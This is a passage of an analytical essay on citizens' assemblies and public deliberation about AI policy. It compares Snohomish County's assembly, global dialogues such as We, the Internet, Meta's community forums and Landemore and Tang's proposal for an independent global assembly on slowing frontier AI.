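If all 29 members voted, a proposal needed 24 votes to pass, so six people could block it, and the proposal on jobs, with 79% support, failed by one vote. This rule protects minorities and gives the council proposals that nearly everyone in the room supported, but it also encourages wording that nobody could object to. A requirement that an AI tool be the best solution, for example, would probably change little, because a county official is unlikely to say that a tool is not the best solution and then buy it. The proposals on disclosure and appeals are more useful because a resident could tell whether the county was complying.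 The final report also included proposals with between 50% and 80% support, marked as having "broad support", so the council can see that the proposal on jobs nearly passed.

The council's resolution committed it to formally receive the recommendations. The Herald expected the council to go further and, after public hearings, say which proposals it planned to implement, which it did not, and why. Mead told Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, that the council probably could not adopt them all, but that he would be disappointed if it filed them away. Members were due to present the report on 8 July, and Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported the council's recognition of their work the following week. Almost four months later, Mead and Nehring were on the programme for a public discussion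 of the assembly. New America's announcement of the event, *Assembling in the Age of AI*, describes the 35 approved recommendations but mentions no measure that the council had adopted.

### Does power over the question explain uptake?

The three cases seem to fit the explanation fairly well. No one was obliged to reply to the Swiss members. The Belgian ministry represented one of 27 governments on a law whose text was already settled, and its panel received a welcome. Snohomish County Council can make rules for its own government, and it received proposals specific enough to turn into rules. The ICO also fits, since it controlled its own guidance.

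Snohomish is also the hardest case to fit with the explanation. Its council had the power to act, had asked for the advice and had two enthusiastic members from opposing parties, yet there is no sign that it had adopted anything by November. The delay may only reflect the time that drafting and public hearings take, and four months is too soon to judge. But if the council has still adopted nothing in another year, it will be hard to argue that power over the question is enough to get an assembly's advice adopted.

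Jessica Rhodes, an assembly member, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of AI. The organisers replied that they had to concentrate on the question they had been given and on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix. In late June, before the members had presented their report, the county council approved an emergency halt to data centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The county therefore did control something important about a subject the organisers had largely set aside, and it acted within weeks of the assembly's final vote. Nothing connects that decision to the assembly. The council passed the binding measure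 through ordinary politics, while the assembly's 35 proposals on the official question were still waiting.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a sponsor's power from the effect of how broad the question was. The sponsor with the most power set the narrowest question, and the two broad questions went to groups whose sponsors had little or no power. Proposals about disclosure may be easier to adopt than a vision for Europe, whoever commissioned them. Britain further complicates the comparison because the Home Office promised much of what the Biometrics Council had wanted without having commissioned the Council, although there is no evidence that the Council influenced the promise.

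Advice can probably lead directly to a rule only if the body receiving it has the power to make that rule. Timing may matter just as much. The ICO had a draft to finish when it consulted its juries and the Biometrics Council. In Belgium the main decision had already been made, and Snohomish County Council had no deadline for a decision. Three assemblies and a regulator are thin evidence, but timing would explain why a sympathetic council with full authority could still be slow.

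### Calls for national assemblies

Politicians and academics have asked for assemblies on a larger scale. The Irish parliament's joint committee on AI made 85 recommendations in its first interim report, including a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the call in its second interim report, on 9 June 2026. James Geoghegan, the committee's vice-chair, argued in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI would affect every sector of the economy and that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action".

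Ireland has better grounds for that argument than most countries. Its 2016–2017 assembly on abortion led to the 2018 referendum that removed the constitutional ban. But that assembly dealt with a particular clause of the constitution, and the government had a definite next step. Geoghegan wants the new one to cover AI, digitalisation and technology, which is closer to the Belgian question than to the one on abortion. The government does not appear to have accepted either recommendation, even though it includes Geoghegan's party, Fine Gael.

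The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* summarises a 2026 report that calls on the British government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with proper resources and a continuing role in decisions. The report came from a one-day event for 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. Because the participants were stakeholders rather than a random sample, the event cannot show that the public wants such an assembly. The university also cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions on AI. Those adults might prefer an assembly, but they might equally prefer a referendum or a more responsive MP.

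Like EPFL, Edinburgh has an interest to declare. It hosts the national supercomputer, and the same report includes a request for long-term government funding commitments to match the machine's status as critical infrastructure. This is a reason for someone else to choose a standing assembly's questions and speakers, not an objection to having one.

The best argument for a permanent assembly is that it could ask what happened to its earlier advice. A group that disbands has to rely on journalists or its convenor to do that. Mhindra Lukka, a member of the Snohomish County assembly, gave a similar reason for wanting an oversight board, which could keep working on accountability after the assembly ended. Even a permanent assembly would need a government that was obliged to reply, and the university's summary of the proposal does not mention such a duty.

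## Global citizens' dialogues compared with forums run by AI companies

The biggest AI companies set rules for users almost everywhere, and there is no world government to consult the public about those rules. Two kinds of organisation have tried to consult people across borders. Participation agencies and charities hold global dialogues and take the results to the United Nations (UN). AI companies run forums in which they pay for public deliberation about their own products or rules.

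### One agenda in 77 countries

Missions Publiques, the French consultancy that worked on the Belgian panel, organised the global dialogue We, the Internet. It began with pilot workshops in 2018 and expanded in 2020. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2020 OF #16 Internet Governance with and for the Citizens* (2020) describes the original plan for more than 60 national partners to hold at least 50 dialogues on a single day, 10 October. The pandemic prevented that. Some groups met in person and others online, and Missions Publiques' *We will be at IGF 2020* (2020) says the dialogues ran throughout October. The usual count is 5,500 citizens in 77 countries. According to Participedia, an online encyclopaedia of public participation, the organisers had hoped for 10,000 people in more than 100 countries.

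The groups followed the same agenda on different dates. Two of the nine sessions were about AI. Every session opened with a video, translated into local languages, that gave background and contrasting views. Participants then discussed the topic in groups and filled in individual questionnaires. Partners in 24 countries added sessions on national concerns. The format is cheap to repeat because one central team writes the material and local organisations do the rest, but it leaves recruitment largely to those organisations.

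Missions Publiques asked its partners to find people who differed in age, gender, education, occupation, region and internet access, and it reviewed each partner's plan. Participedia's *We, the internet* (2020) reports that most partners combined their own networks, social media and random letters, while some sent recruiters onto the street. ECAST's *Dialogues on the Future of the Internet* (2020) reports that organisers in the United States took online applications from adults living near five cities or areas and planned to choose about 100 of them for diversity. This is closer to purposive recruitment than to a lottery. Of all participants, 39% were under 25 and 26.5% were between 25 and 34, so about two-thirds were under 35. Recruiting through local partners did reach some people whom an online survey would miss, including Rohingya refugees in a camp on the Myanmar-Bangladesh border.

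The participants' clearest message on AI was that they did not know enough about it. Missions Publiques' *The Global Citizens’ Dialogue on Ai & the Metaverse* reports that their first main recommendation was to hold more dialogues, because they felt unable to have an informed discussion and suspected that companies and governments had the same problem. Their second was that AI governance should leave nobody out and should involve citizens. In the questionnaires, 72% said AI should be dealt with at global level, according to Missions Publiques' *What citizens think about the Internet and its future*, and 87.1% wanted citizens' dialogues to become a normal part of decisions about the internet. The second figure should be discounted somewhat, because people who have just taken part in a dialogue are likely to favour holding more. The recommendation to hold more dialogues is more useful, since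 these participants had only two sessions to cover the whole of AI, while the jurors in Manchester and Coventry had five days for a single trade-off.

Technology companies helped to fund the project through its advisory board, which included Google and Facebook alongside UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the German foreign ministry, the Wikimedia Foundation, the World Economic Forum and the Internet Society. According to the project's results report, as quoted by Participedia, the board "supports the process financially and in-kind". More importantly, the board also set the project's main direction and identified the key topics. People from Google and Facebook then spoke on the panel that discussed the preliminary results. Even so, participants ranked researchers first and the private sector last when considering who should have more power over internet policy.

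Missions Publiques says the office of the UN Secretary-General used the project's results in its Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. But the UN published that roadmap in June 2020, four months before the main dialogues, so it could have drawn only on earlier stages of the project. Missions Publiques also credits its Rwandan partnership with helping to shape a law on startups and a national AI policy. Such influence would be unusually concrete, but the claim comes from a document meant to attract partners and help with fundraising, and the document cites no clause in the law or the policy.

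### The dialogue planned for 2024

The same 2023 document announced a Global Citizens' Dialogue on AI and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). Missions Publiques planned pilots in five countries in October 2023 and dialogues in about 70 countries in June 2024, followed by a year of presenting the results to policymakers.

The main dialogue almost certainly did not take place as planned, though some of the pilots may have gone ahead. There is no sign of a results report, a participant count or a list of host countries, all of which the 2020 project produced. In February 2025, eight months after the planned date, Missions Publiques launched a new scheme for a global deliberation on AI. Two of its staff wrote the announcement, Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives*, and the global project they cited as proof that the method works was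 the one from 2020. They are very unlikely to have left out a 70-country dialogue on AI held the previous year.

Missions Publiques and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab founded the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI and launched it at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The coalition planned to involve 10,000 citizens from more than 100 countries in 2025 and 2026, through local dialogues and a global version of Fishkin's Deliberative Poll. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* lists the governments of France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as supporters, along with more than 80 civil society organisations and companies. During the summit, the École normale supérieure and Yale University held an assembly of about 70 students. As of late 2026, the coalition does not appear to have published results from the 10,000 citizens.

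### A citizens' track at the UN

The coalition and Missions Publiques also support a campaign for a citizens' track in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute is another supporter of the campaign, and Connected by Data, which advocates for a public say over data, is its interim secretariat. More than 50 people joined the campaign's first call in March 2026, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

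*A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Davies and three co-authors, asks leaders to create "docking points", places in the official process where delegates would hear and consider evidence from public deliberations around the world. It also asks funders to pay for community assemblies and for the institutions that would link them to global meetings. The request is modest, since the campaign does not ask the UN to obey an assembly. It also addresses the main weakness of We, the Internet, which was that no one was required to consider its results.

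The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The campaign launched its white paper and organised a session during a day of events for companies, researchers and civil society, described in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This gave the campaign an audience, but there is no sign that it gained a formal link to the Dialogue. CADE's main themes from the co-chairs' summary include cooperation among governments and "multistakeholder engagement", which usually means hearing from organisations. They do not include deliberation by ordinary citizens.

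The Geneva Dialogue did not create a citizens' track, and on 31 July the campaign published recommendations for supporting one at the next Dialogue. By September, it was designing a toolkit for community assemblies, according to the Citizens' Track on AI website. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so the campaign has less than a year to persuade governments to set aside time for evidence from these assemblies, few of which have produced any yet.

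### Meta asks about its chatbots

Meta, Facebook's parent company, had a much shorter route from advice to decision. In October 2023 it sponsored a Community Forum on generative AI, which produces text and images. The method was again the Deliberative Poll, provided by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, designed and ran the event. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) reports a sample of 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The guiding question was "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?"

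Participants gave their views on policy proposals before and after the hearings and discussion. Topics included how open chatbots should be with users, how long they should keep data and how they should handle cultural differences. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT. The lab's full report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024) found that where users and non-users differed, non-users were generally more cautious and much less willing to let a chatbot be offensive. Discussion generally narrowed these gaps, and both groups changed their views. This is a better sign than a shift by non-users alone, which might have meant only that the more enthusiastic participants had persuaded them.

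Participants' opinion of AI in general also improved. NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that the share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Participants in the other three countries started out more favourable and became more so. The American change was a net 18 people, and each figure would have a margin of error of about five points even if the sample were perfectly random, so the forum's results cannot establish that most Americans would view AI positively after deliberating.

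Participants came to view AI more favourably both in the company's forum and in the Swiss assembly, which no AI company funded. A reader might suspect that the company slanted its briefing materials, since it sells AI products, but learning about a technology in a friendly group may be enough to make people warm to it.

It is much less clear what Meta did with the advice. Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. She also promised another forum in more countries, which Meta later held. On its own use of the results, Meta refers in *Community Forums* to "rich insights for our product and policy development". There appears to be no public list of chatbot rules or features that Meta changed, kept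 or rejected because of the forum. If these forums produce concrete and actionable recommendations, as the Behavioural Insights Team says, Meta could easily publish such a list.

The next forum, in October 2024, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Meta reports 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) says they discussed how agents should offer "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. The first question assumes that agents should be proactive and personalised. Participants who preferred agents that wait for instructions could presumably have said so in discussion, but they would have been disputing the question's premise.

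Other companies have gathered opinions on a larger scale with less deliberation. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week, according to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* by Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist and leading advocate of citizens' assemblies. The interviews were not a mini-public, because the participants were all customers and did not talk to one another.

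An earlier Anthropic experiment shows more clearly what a company can do with public advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans, and Anthropic trained a model on them. The model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. No government in this field has turned public advice into a working system so directly. But Anthropic was free not to use the public's principles, and Landemore complains that the new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, was written by a small internal team with help from the model and a few outside experts.

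### Which has the better claim to legitimacy?

The five questions about who pays, frames, selects, informs and answers give different results for the two kinds of exercise:

| Question | We, the Internet (2020) | Meta's forum on generative AI (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissions and pays? | Missions Publiques, with support from governments, international bodies, charities and companies | Meta |
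| Who frames the question? | Missions Publiques and an advisory board that included Google and Facebook | Meta and its partners, in a series about Meta's products |
| Who picks the members? | National partners, using plans that Missions Publiques reviewed | The forum's organisers, working for or with Meta |
| Who picks the evidence? | Missions Publiques, through shared videos | The forum's organisers, using experts, academics and others |
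| Who must answer the advice? | Nobody | Nobody, though Meta could act at once |

We, the Internet does better on the first two questions. Google shared a board with UNESCO, a foreign ministry and the Wikimedia Foundation, and sponsors with different aims can restrain one another. Meta had no such partners, so it could ask how a chatbot should behave without asking whether to release one, and nobody else was in a position to add that question.

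Meta's forum probably had the better method. Its participants concentrated on one subject and answered the same questions before and after the forum, so an outsider can see what changed. Meta also had full control over the product, which, judging by the Snohomish County assembly and the other cases, should have made it more likely to act on the results. It may have, but Meta has not made enough information public to tell.

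Executives can learn from a company forum what people would accept, but the forum does not make them answerable to those people. A county council that shelves its assembly's proposals has to face voters, some of whom took part, while a company faces customers, who may not know that a forum took place. Austin (2026) makes this complaint about AI executives in general in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. She quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice.

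The distinction between independent dialogues and company forums is also less clear than it appears in the table, because some organisations are involved in both. Facebook supported We, the Internet and took part in its advisory board, then, as Meta, sponsored its own forums. The Stanford lab ran those forums with Meta and later co-founded the coalition that wants to bring citizens into global governance. The coalition's members include private companies. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 programme Democratic Inputs to AI, which funded ten teams to test ways of consulting the public, and she thinks the company never followed it up on the scale it could have. Public bodies also have connections to AI companies. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, notes that Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's new chief global affairs officer, was a key figure in designing Engaged California,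 the state's online platform for public deliberation.

None of this shows that anyone altered a result. Few people know how to run a deliberation in dozens of countries, and few organisations will pay for one, so some overlap is hard to avoid. But a lab that hopes for another commission has a reason not to press its sponsor too hard about the last project. Organisers could reduce the problem by publishing each funder's contribution and having someone outside the project choose the questions.

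### An assembly independent of labs and governments

In August 2026 Landemore was still willing to let AI companies start the process. She wanted them to use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months, because no government had comparable reach. The participants would then deliberate online, and national assemblies and a global one would follow, ideally convened by the UN. She conceded that a text based on the views of a huge but possibly unrepresentative group would have limited legitimacy, and that the models summarising those views have their own biases.

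Landemore's September proposal puts independence first. By then, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower development of the most advanced AI and promised to let outside evaluators into their companies. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the companies still cannot simply agree to slow down, because each fears that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other.

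The paper compares the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. As an invented example, suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 4 and racing ahead at 3, and gets 0 if it slows down while its rivals race. If it believes its rivals will keep their word with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, which is better than racing only when *p* is above 3/4. Below that, the company races even though it would prefer a shared slowdown, because it lacks confidence in the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the company would do better by racing even if *p* were 1, and only enforcement could help.

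In a stag hunt, players can cooperate without being forced, but something has to raise *p*. Landemore and Tang say this takes verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators could provide the verification, but not if the companies both hire them and set the risk thresholds, because a rival company would have little reason to trust the result and a rival government even less. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments.

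But independence does not equip an assembly to be this kind of witness. Whether a company has secretly started a large training run is a technical fact that 100 or 1,000 ordinary people could learn only from the evaluators. A government that distrusted the evaluators would have no reason to believe an assembly that relied on them. Monitoring must also continue for years, while most assemblies disband. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes a related criticism of Landemore's wider approach. It argues that researchers should pay less attention to short-lived groups chosen by lot and more to enduring publics, which shape how people behave collectively over time.

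The proposal looks stronger if the assembly has a different job. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance on how officials respond to emergencies, and afterwards review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Citizens would decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the inspections to specialists. This would meet Landemore and Tang's objection to companies choosing their own thresholds.

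A global assembly would not settle who has to obey. Lafont's objection to blind deference is stronger when a few hundred people speak for eight billion. If the assembly only advises, its influence depends on whether the US and Chinese governments choose to listen. In her August essay, Landemore compared a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. She also acknowledged that many signatories violate it daily and that its influence took decades to build. A company judging this year whether its rivals will slow down needs assurance much sooner.
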